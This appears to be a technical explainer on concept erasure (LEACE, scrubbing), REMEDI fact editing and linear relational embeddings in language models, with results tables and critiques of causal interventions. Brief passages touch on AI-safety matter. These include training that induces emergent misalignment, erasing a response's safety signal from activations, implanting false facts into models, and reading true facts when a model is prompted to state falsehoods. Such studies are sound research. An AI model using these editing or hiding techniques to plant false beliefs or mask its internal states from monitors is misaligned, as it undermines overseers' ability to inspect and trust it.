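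Deleting part of speech does the most harm at layer 11, but linear probes read it best from earlier layers, so the layer where a property is most readable need not be the one where deleting it does the most harm. However, layer 11 is also the second-to-last layer. Later layers may be able to recover the part of speech after an early edit, using whatever still identifies the word, but only one layer remains to do this after an edit at layer 11. The experiment may therefore show where BERT can no longer recover from the deletion, which is not necessarily where it uses the information.

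Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran a fuller comparison on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For each eraser, they also removed the same number of random directions. When the input included the word to be predicted, the unedited model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table gives accuracy after each edit, in percent.

| Property erased | LEACE | Random control for LEACE | INLP | Random control for INLP |
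|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 86.8 | 93.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 71.0 | 94.0 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 90.2 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 90.2 |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than its own random control, so we can't infer from those results what BERT uses. LEACE did more damage than its control every time, including when BERT could not see the word. In that setting, erasing fine-grained part of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 37.6%, while the control lowered it only to 56.6%.

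The errors were mostly on function words. When LEACE erased coarse part of speech, accuracy fell by 68 percentage points on determiners and 60 on conjunctions, but did not change on verbs. This is plausible, since knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few options, while knowing that it is a verb still leaves thousands.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the true labels back to the edited activations. Accuracy then reached 96.6–96.8% after LEACE and 87.1–96.6% after INLP. They take the difference as evidence that LEACE removed little besides the target. The comparison supports that, but since some accuracies exceed the unedited model's 94.1%, the labels or the output layer used in this test must have done more than restore what was erased. The results come from a single run.

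### Every layer at once

To stop later layers from recovering the concept, Belrose and colleagues introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer:

1. Collect the activations that enter the first layer, and fit LEACE to them and the labels.
2. Apply the edit, and run the layer on the edited activations.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the activations that come out, apply it, and continue in the same way through the last layer.

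An edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so the edits are fitted in sequence, each on activations that all the earlier edits have already changed. If a researcher instead fitted all the edits on the unedited model and then switched them on together, the edit at layer 10 would be applied to activations unlike those used to fit it. The class averages might then differ after the edit, and a linear probe could find the concept again.

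They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, three from Meta's LLaMA family and four from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained for this kind of study. The part-of-speech labels came from an automatic tagger. They used about 4.2 million tokens for fitting and the same number for evaluation. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same rank at each layer, drawing a new subspace for each batch of text.

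The scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text. Lower scores are better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
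| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They note that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance. On LLaMA 30B, SAL raises the loss by 2.54 bits per byte and LEACE by 1.34. Both methods remove all linear information about part of speech, so the extra 1.20 bits from SAL must come from other damage.

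### How much of the damage is collateral?

LEACE makes the smallest edit as measured by squared distance, but a different edit might disturb the later layers less. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than the frequency-only predictor, so they must have made confident mistakes. Missing information can't explain their scores, because a model that had lost only part of speech could still use the topic and much of the wording, and even one that had lost all the context could output the token frequencies and score 2.66.

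For Pythia 6.9B, lost information can't explain all of the harm. The score rose by 2.93 bits per byte, from 0.64 to 3.57. Losing all context would only raise it to 2.66, so at least 0.91 bits of the increase comes from the model malfunctioning. This is probably because the edits moved activations into regions that never occurred in training.

Pythia 1.4B and the LLaMA models stayed below the frequency baseline, but that baseline is so weak that they could also have suffered considerable collateral damage. Scrubbing raised the loss of Pythia 6.9B by nearly twice as many bits as that of Pythia 1.4B, and it's hard to see why the larger model would depend on part of speech twice as much. I trust the direction of the result, which agrees with the BERT experiments, more than the size of any number in the LEACE column.

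*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests more directly whether erasure damages other information. It scrubbed syntactic features from models trained for translation and for converting sentences into logical form. It then trained a new linear classifier on the scrubbed activations to translate content words from English into Japanese word by word, which requires no syntax. Performance fell only slightly. This shows that information about the words survived, but not that the model's own later layers could still use it.

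Belrose and colleagues suggested training a model with the edit in place so that its layers could adapt, but wondered whether the model would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. In a follow-up, *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), LEACE reliably made features harder for networks to learn, while erasers that also target quadratic information backfired.

### Is a random subspace a fair comparison?

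Random erasure barely affected the larger models, but this does not establish that the damage was specific to part of speech, because the control matches only the number of dimensions removed. Projecting out k random dimensions from a d-dimensional space removes, on average, a fraction k/d of an activation's squared length. For 17 of the 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA 7B, that is about 0.4%. Directions that separate nouns from verbs may account for far more of the squared length.

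Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' BERT measurements show the size of the mismatch. They report the cosine similarity between activations before and after each edit, where 1 means that the direction is unchanged. For grammatical relations, removing 41 random directions gave a similarity of 0.97, while removing 41 directions with mean projection, an orthogonal edit based on class averages, gave 0.83. For an orthogonal projection, the share of squared length removed is one minus the square of the cosine, so the random edit removed about 6% and the targeted edit about 31%. This conversion doesn't apply to LEACE, which is not orthogonal, but its similarity of 0.92 was also lower than its control's 0.97.

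The mismatch can be extreme when a concept dominates the space. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) examined embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French, and found that the single direction of greatest variance separated the two languages. Erasing language is therefore bound to change these embeddings much more than erasing a typical random direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes a similar problem with its own control. Removing a concept direction reduced the separation between classes 2,552 times as much as removing a typical random direction. But in a model with d dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any fixed direction, so the ratio partly reflects the number of dimensions.

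A fairer control would change the activations by the same amount as the real edit. Even that control would not show that the edit affects only its target. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful advice while projecting a small subspace out of its activations. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. But the edit also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training examples taught, so it blocked more than the unwanted generalisation.

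### Narrower concepts

Part of speech is a demanding test case because nearly every word has one and it is tied to much of grammar. Belrose and colleagues called for experiments that erase much narrower concepts and test whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes close to this design, although on BERT. It used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) at each of the 12 layers, with a random control that matched both the rank and the energy of the edit. The effects were specific to the erased concept in eight of 11 checks. One of the problem cases was a negation task on which BERT already scored 96.3%, so the test could not detect a drop. On another, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at deeper layers slightly improved performance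 on average. Testing only layer 6 would have suggested a clear causal effect.

Researchers have since erased other concepts from newer models. *MANCE* (2026) compared LEACE with nonlinear erasers at the middle layer of models from 13 language-model families. In one of its datasets, the goal was to erase whether a response was safe while preserving which of two responses people found more helpful. Testing both matters because a method could easily hide safety by damaging all the other information about the response in the activation. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used LEACE to erase whether a prompt was political.

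*LIBERTy* (2026) used LEACE to estimate how much individual symptoms influence a model's diagnosis, by comparing its predictions before and after erasure. It applied the method only to symptoms because a symptom can be absent, whereas erasing someone's gender or occupation has no obvious real-world counterpart. But LEACE moves the average activations of patients with and without a cough to the same overall average, so the edited activation doesn't represent a patient without a cough. The change in the prediction may therefore differ from the change caused by removing the cough from the patient's description.

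## REMEDI: writing a new fact into the representation of a name

Erasure can remove information from an activation but can't add any. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduced REMEDI, short for representation mediation, which turns a fact written in English into a vector and adds the vector to the activation of a name. If the edit works, the model continues the text as though the fact were true of that person or thing.

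### From "plays the oboe" to "the concert hall"

Suppose the prompt is "John went to work at" and the new fact is that John plays the oboe. REMEDI runs the model on text containing "plays the oboe" and averages the activations of those tokens to get a vector, h_attr. It then takes the activation of "John" at one chosen layer, h_entity, and replaces it with

z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

The remaining layers run as usual. If W and b are good, "the concert hall" becomes a likely continuation.

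The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every name and attribute, so a researcher who has trained them on a few thousand examples can compute a vector for a new phrase without further training.

One way to choose W and b would be to train a probe that predicts from h_entity and h_attr whether the name has the attribute. Hernandez and colleagues decided against this because a probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses. They instead insert z into the model, look at the output, and adjust W and b to minimise

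L = L_tgt + λ₁L_prior + λ₂L_KL

- **Raise the target.** L_tgt is −log p("the concert hall") after the edit, so it falls as the target becomes more probable.
- **Lower the prior fact.** L_prior is log p(old answer). London Bridge, for example, has a strong association with London, so an edit that moves it to Arizona must also make "London" less probable. John has no such history, and the term is unnecessary.
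- **Leave the tokens in between alone.** L_KL measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions between the name and the answer, here while it reads "went to work at". Without this term, the editor could learn a vector that makes the model predict "the concert hall" everywhere.

### Occupations

The first experiment used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The prompt was one sentence from a person's biography followed by a phrase such as "Anita has the occupation of", and the model had to rank 28 occupations. GPT-J often failed to use the biography. For example, after a sentence about Anita's legal office, it predicted that she was a Licensed Practical Nurse.

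Hernandez and colleagues trained the editor on 5,000 biographies, using prompts that contained only the name, and tested it on 5,000 others. They computed h_attr from the same sentence that the model saw, so the editor had no extra information about the person. The table shows accuracy in percent, including their results for two other models.

| Model | Biography in prompt, unedited | Biography in prompt, edited | Name only, unedited | Name only, edited |
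|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 7.9 | 8.4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-J | 55 | 71 | 5 | 66 |
| Llama-2-13b | 71 | 72 | 4 | 64 |

The name-only results are more informative. A first name is almost no evidence of a person's job, so nearly all the information about the job must have come from the added vector.

The rise from 55% to 71% is harder to interpret. The editor was trained on 5,000 labelled biographies and the unedited model was not, so some of the gain may come from W having learned to sort biographies into 28 occupations. A classifier trained directly on h_attr would have been a useful comparison. The gain also nearly disappears in Llama-2-13b, which makes better use of the biography without editing.

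### Changing known facts

The second experiment used CounterFact, a benchmark of false claims, for example that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. Hernandez and colleagues compared REMEDI with stating the new fact in the prompt, with fine-tuning, and with ROME, which inserts a fact through a rank-one change to the weights of one MLP.

| Method | New answer beats old (%) | Similar entities unaffected (%) | Consistency | Essence |
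|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

Consistency measures how similar the generated text is to Wikipedia articles about other entities with the new attribute. Essence measures how similar the model's descriptions of the entity are before and after the edit.

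REMEDI gets a perfect score on similar entities because it edits only the name that the user selects, at inference time. *ALOE* (2026) divides knowledge editing into a write problem (what to add) and an address problem (which activations should receive it). REMEDI solves the first and leaves the second to the user. A weight edit such as ROME's is always active and has to solve both, so the two methods' scores on this measure are not directly comparable.

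Side effects on the edited entity are a better test, and here REMEDI did worse than prompting. After an edit changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. After an edit changed Wiener schnitzel's origin to Japan, it described the dish as an anime series. After an edit changed a player's position to quarterback, it gave the player's greatest strength as "quarterback quarterback quarterback quarterback".

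The editor generalised to attributes absent from its training data. It succeeded on 95.5% of edits with these attributes, compared with 99.5% of other edits, so W does more than store memorised answers.

In a further experiment, REMEDI gave ordinary objects new features. An olive made of metal, for example, should probably also be shiny. After the edits, the probability of such related features rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, while that of unrelated features rose by 0.2. When the prompt stated the new feature instead, the probability of related features rose by only 0.4 points. The connection between the features may come partly from W as well as from GPT-J, because each training example gave the editor one feature and trained it to raise the probability of another that people often associate with it.

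### Predicting errors from the same vectors

The vector W h_attr + b can also serve as a probe. Hernandez and colleagues took its dot product with the unedited activation of a name. If the activation for "London Bridge" had a larger dot product with the vector for "located in Arizona" than with the one for "located in London", they predicted that the model would get the location wrong. They also tried to predict when the model would ignore a new fact in its prompt.

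They scored the predictions with the φ coefficient, the correlation between predicted and actual errors, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Method, on GPT-J | Errors about known facts | Errors about facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| REMEDI | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Probe trained on true facts | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| REMEDI on a randomly initialised GPT-J | 0.09 | 0.04 |
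| Classifier trained on labelled errors | 0.93 | 0.93 |

These predictions are weak, and they were even weaker in Llama-2-13b (0.19 and 0.07) and close to guessing in GPT2-XL (0.05 and 0.01). The method also requires someone to know the right answer and a plausible wrong one in advance. But training did not reward alignment with unedited activations, so the GPT-J result is some evidence that REMEDI's vectors overlap with the model's own encoding of facts.

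### Did the editor find the fact's encoding or create an effect?

Training a vector to change the model's output ensures that it has an effect, but the model may never use that vector when it processes ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction so that replacing an activation's value along it with the value from another prompt changes the output as intended.

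Suppose an activation has two entries, (d, m), and later layers use only m. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, so the prompts differ only in d, which has no effect on the output. Replacing B's component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with A's adds (1, 1) to B's activation, which becomes (0, 1). Later layers now receive m = 1, a value that neither prompt produces. Copying the whole activation from A would have left m at 0, so the output would not have changed.

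Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in the MLP layers of real models, both in a task about names and in factual recall. They also showed that one-dimensional swaps are approximately equivalent to rank-one weight edits, which may explain why such edits can succeed at layers that don't seem to store the fact. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

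Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where REMEDI operates, less prone to the problem than MLP layers. But REMEDI has more freedom than DAS, whose swaps can move an activation only as far as the two prompts differ along the chosen direction. REMEDI can add any vector that W and b can produce, so in the example it could add (0, 1).

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns the comparison with copying the whole activation into a general test. If Δ is the difference between two activations and w is the gradient of the output, copying the whole activation changes the output by about w·Δ. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the same total. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the swap along (1, 1)/√2 contributes +1 and the remainder contributes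 −1.

On movie reviews, intervening on a trained DAS direction in a small Qwen model moved the output 3.0 times as far as copying the whole final activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the method's objective, from maximizing the target's probability to matching the effect of the full copy. Across fourteen models, this change brought the direction's effect at the final activation close to that of the full copy.

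They did not test REMEDI, but its objective has the same feature. L_tgt keeps rewarding a higher target probability, and L_prior has no lower limit. On CounterFact, REMEDI produced the new answer 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% when the fact was stated in the prompt. This is useful for controlling GPT-J, but it is a reason for caution when studying how GPT-J represents facts, because the edit has a stronger effect than stating the fact. A more direct test would copy the name's activation from a text that has already established the fact and compare the effect with that of REMEDI's edit.

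### Large vectors and unusual places

Another reason for caution is that, on CounterFact, the added vector was many times larger than the activation it modified. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions move activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the deviation, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that ordinary text leaves inactive. The size of an edit alone doesn't show which of these is happening.

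Hernandez and colleagues suggested that vectors may need to be large for later layers to attend to them. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found such a mechanism in weight edits made with ROME and a related method, MEMIT. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's signal at the edited layer was 35 times the normal size. Later attention layers responded strongly to it, while later MLPs processed the original fact much as before. Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask that switched off 4.5–15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. Across three models, the mask made the original answer more probable than the new one again for 68–82% of edits that were not used in training. These edits had suppressed the old facts without deleting them. REMEDI's large vectors may work in the same way, but this has not been tested.

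REMEDI may also write facts where the model would not put them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how nine models retrieve facts listed in a prompt, such as "Tim loves tea". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Tim" cannot contain information from "tea". The models instead find the answer later, using its position in the list, the word paired with it, or a pointer to the answer itself. When REMEDI adds "plays the oboe" to a name at the start of a prompt, it changes an activation that a later sentence could not have affected.

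This objection doesn't apply to facts the model learned in training. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) took the prompt "The birthplace of Alfred Bernhard Nobel is" and replaced the name's activation with that of another person's name. The model then ranked the other person's birthplace higher, and the effect was strongest when they made the swap in early layers. The swap involved no training, so the result is good evidence that a name's activation normally carries such facts.

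Even a perfectly natural effect would not identify a unique vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that many different vectors have the same effect for small edits, because adding a component that doesn't affect the later layers' output to a steering vector doesn't change the result. Their experiments are weaker evidence, since two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had similar effects, but this could also mean that neither did much.

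### Editors since REMEDI

One response to these objections is to fit the edit to activations that the model itself produces. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) collects last-layer activations for many prompts that depend on a fact, including paraphrases and implications such as "The son of the US president is". It then collects activations for the same prompts preceded by text that leads the model to give the new answers. SAKE applies the affine map m(h) = Ah + c that gives the old activations the mean and covariance of the new ones. A formula gives A and c without training on the edited output, so no training objective rewards an exaggerated effect. But an edit at the last layer reveals little about how earlier layers use the fact.

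Natural language autoencoders also convert text into activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a system in which one part writes an English description of an activation, and another part reads the description and applies a learned affine map to reconstruct the activation. The map resembles W h_attr + b, but its target is an activation that actually occurred. Linear relational embeddings instead compute the map from the model's own derivatives.

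Other editing methods still train on the model's output. Liu and colleagues use a small network to replace the activations of names, and report up to 10,000 simultaneous edits without much loss of general ability. Their objective, like REMEDI's, raises the probability of the new answer and penalises changes elsewhere, so the same doubts apply. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to turn an instruction into a steering vector. On unseen instructions in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, it scored 0.93 out of 2, while ordinary prompting scored 1.09. REMEDI may therefore have beaten prompting in GPT-J largely because older models followed prompts poorly. Hernandez and colleagues noted that most of their example prompts already worked in GPT-4 without an edit.

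Producing the new answer is also a fairly weak test of whether a model has absorbed a fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested whether implanted facts affect reasoning several steps away, survive direct challenges, and have representations that resemble genuine knowledge when measured with linear probes. Prompting and mechanistic edits failed to implant facts this deeply. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents that treated the fact as true often succeeded, but facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained brittle.

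## Linear relational embeddings: reading and changing facts with one affine map

REMEDI trains its affine map on the output it is supposed to produce, so the map's strong effect is unsurprising. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) instead calculate an affine map from the model's own derivatives, without any training. They use it to study relations such as "plays the instrument", which links a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet). They call the map a linear relational embedding, or LRE, a name that Paccanaro and Hinton introduced around 2000 for an earlier kind of network.

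### From derivatives to a map

When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", the middle-layer activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" contains a good deal of information about the musician. Let s be this activation, and let o be the final-layer activation at "the", which determines the logits for the next word. The layers in between compute o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt. F is a complicated nonlinear function, but the hypothesis is that for some relations it is close to affine in s across all possible subjects.

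The Jacobian J₀ of F at one subject s₀ is a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the output changes as entry j of the input changes. A first-order Taylor expansion uses it to approximate F near s₀:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J₀(s − s₀) = J₀s + [F(s₀, c) − J₀s₀]

This is already an affine map, but it is only reliable near Miles Davis. To get one map for the whole relation, Hernandez and colleagues average over eight subjects:

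W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

For each subject, the prompt begins with the other seven facts as examples, so that the model continues with an instrument rather than some other phrase. The average is a good estimate if F's departures from a straight line, and the slopes of those departures, cancel out across subjects. Eight facts are far fewer than the 5,000 biographies used to train REMEDI's editor on occupations.

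### Why the slope needs scaling

The map's output changes too little from one subject to the next. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that the actual change in F between pairs of subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the change W predicts. They partly blame layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, because it allows the Jacobian to predict the right direction of change but the wrong size. Averaging slopes can also underestimate the change when a function is flat near the subjects and steep between them. For example, tanh has a slope of 0.07 at both −2 and 2, but its average slope between those points is 0.48.

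The fix is to multiply the slope by a constant β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

In GPT-J, setting β to 2.25 for all relations raised the average rate at which the map reproduced the model's answer to 59%, from 43% with β = 1.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a slightly different constant term, which makes the role of β easier to see. Their map is the average over the eight subjects of

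F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first part, called the anchor, is the same for every subject. If the second part is too small, the anchor dominates and the map gives nearly the same object regardless of the subject.

### Predicting answers and inverting the map

Hernandez and colleagues test each map in two ways. The first, *faithfulness*, is the share of new subjects for which LRE(s) and the model have the same most probable token. It measures agreement with the model, not the truth, although they test only facts that the model gets right. They compare only the first token of each object.

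*Causality* is the success rate of edits made by running the map backwards. Suppose we want the model to answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. Cat Stevens played the guitar, so we take his activation s′ and the resulting output o′. If the map is right, subtracting the two equations gives

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

The constant b cancels, and solving for the difference gives the edit Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)/β, which we add to Miles Davis's activation before running the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. In practice, the division by β is left out because larger edits worked better, so each edit on GPT-J is 2.25 times as long as the formula gives.

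Inverting W needs care. Suppose W = diag(2, 0.1), a matrix that doubles the first entry of its input and shrinks the second to a tenth, and suppose we want the output to change by (1, 0.2). The full inverse divides the first entry by 2 and the second by 0.1, giving the edit (0.5, 2). A rank-one pseudoinverse inverts only the strongest direction and ignores the other, giving (0.5, 0).

According to the map, the second edit changes the output by (1, 0), so it misses the 0.2. But the first edit is about four times as long, and nearly all of its length lies in a direction that hardly affects the output. It also magnifies errors. If half of the desired 0.2 were noise, the full inverse would turn that 0.1 into one unit of unwanted movement. A longer edit also moves the activation further from the points where the derivatives were measured. Giving up a small part of the intended change is usually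 better than accepting these problems.

On GPT-J, edit success rose as the rank of the pseudoinverse increased to about 256 and then fell, while faithfulness stayed level. The best ranks for individual relations were between 17 and 243, out of a possible 4,096.

### Results on 47 relations

The dataset contains 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. It covers facts about famous people and places, as well as common sense, grammar and stereotypes, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues searched for the layer and rank that gave the highest edit success. The table shows some of their results on GPT-J.

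| Relation | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

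Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. The simpler alternatives, such as adding a constant vector to s or fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples, did worse. The method also did poorly when applied to the subject's initial token vector, so the early layers must add information that the map depends on.

For company CEOs, no method got above 6%, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The relations with the lowest scores mostly have names of people or companies as their objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves these names by a more complicated, nonlinear process. That may be right, but these relations also have hundreds of possible answers. A small error in the map is more likely to rank the wrong answer first when there are 287 CEOs to choose from than when there are five sports.

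A low score also shows only that this particular affine map fails. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the Jacobian approximation crude and instead train a linear probe on the activation for a text alone. The probe is trained to predict the probabilities the model would give if it were also asked a question about the text, such as what tense it is in. They compare the probe's probabilities with the model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For tense, the divergence was about 0.02 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 on Gemma-2-2B.

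The probe found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed. Its target is the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong, so it can't succeed just by learning the correct answers. On Llama, for instance, it approximately recovered the model's mistaken judgements about whether a statement was subjective. But the probe only has to divide probability among a few options, which is much easier than naming a CEO, so we still don't know whether a better affine map exists for the hardest relations.

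The best layer for reading a fact also depends on which token the model has to predict next. For athletes' sports, faithfulness was good from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then collapsed. It did not collapse when the prompt was shortened so that the sport came directly after the name. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers replace information about the athlete with a prediction of the next token, which is "plays" in the normal prompt and the sport in the short one.

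### The attribute lens

The attribute lens uses the same map to inspect a model. It applies the LRE for a chosen relation to any activation and converts the result into word probabilities. For example, on the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", one lens gives the sport the former senator played (basketball) and another gives his university (Princeton), although the prompt mentions neither.

Hernandez and colleagues used the lens on two types of prompt written to make GPT-J give a false answer. The first type stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, then left a third copy unfinished. The second stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each type, all about facts that GPT-J otherwise gets right. They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, "England" in this example. The table shows how often the true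 answer ranked first or in the top three.

| | True answer first | True answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repetition, attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction, model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction, attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

So the lens can usually still read "London" from the activation at "England" when the model is about to write "Oslo". We would expect this if the model stores facts at the subject and, at a later position, copies the false answer from earlier in the prompt. This doesn't make the lens a general lie detector, because GPT-J was following a pattern or an instruction to repeat, and the user has to know which relation to check. Even with the right relation, the lens's top three answers didn't include the true one for 22–29% of prompts.

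### Why edits succeed where the map predicts poorly

Across all relations, edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, while faithfulness was 59%. The two scores are strongly correlated, at 0.84. Hernandez and colleagues take this as evidence that a map that changes the output also describes the computation. The correlation falls to 0.74 when the layer and rank are tuned for faithfulness instead of edit success. Hernandez and colleagues also chose β to make the two scores agree as well as possible, so 0.84 is close to the best the method can do. At β = 1, the correlation is only 0.58.

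Three things could explain why edits do better than predictions. To predict faithfully, the map must produce the right object by itself, whereas an edit starts from o′, which the model has already computed for another subject. Errors in b, which affect predictions, cancel in edits. The model's later layers also run after an edit, and they may correct a change that is only roughly in the right direction.

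But an edit might also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed for swaps along trained directions. They call a direction *disconnected* if it varies between prompts but has no effect on the output, and *dormant* if it could affect the output but hardly varies.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

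h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The unit h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. Replacing h₃ with its value from another input, x′, changes the output to x′. Replacing the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from x′ also changes the output to x′, even though that direction does not involve h₃.

The same network is a useful test for LREs. The Jacobian of y with respect to h is (0, 2, 1), and since the network is linear, the resulting map predicts the output perfectly. Inverting it with the pseudoinverse gives the edit

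Δh = (x′ − x)(0, 0.4, 0.2)

This edit always succeeds, but 80% of its effect comes through h₂, a unit that is zero for every real input. Derivatives measure what the output would respond to, which can include directions in which ordinary activations never vary. So even perfect faithfulness and edit success would not prove that an LRE edit uses the normal pathway.

Hernandez and colleagues also replaced the whole activation for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens, and found that their edits succeeded about as often as this full replacement at each layer. This is evidence that the edits are not far more powerful than natural changes in the activation. Writing the final-layer vector o′ directly into the subject's position gave different results, so the edit does more than insert the answer. Comparing success rates would not reveal the problem in the three-unit network, because the edit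 and the full replacement give exactly the same output there. Comparing the vectors themselves would reveal it, because the natural difference between two inputs points along (1, 0, 1) and has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the edit.

### Is the illusion real?

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, using unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. To do this, it tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers trained one direction in an MLP and another in the residual stream to carry this information, then measured the percentage by which swapping activations along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

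| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part of it that the next step of the calculation discards, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Effective directions turned up even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, which suggests that such directions need not reflect anything the model has learned.

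In their reply, Wu and colleagues applied the test to the three-unit network, where everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. Part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, a swap from x = 1 to x′ = 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer. They argue that natural activations will generally vary along some directions that don't affect later layers, and that this is just a fact about the network's geometry.

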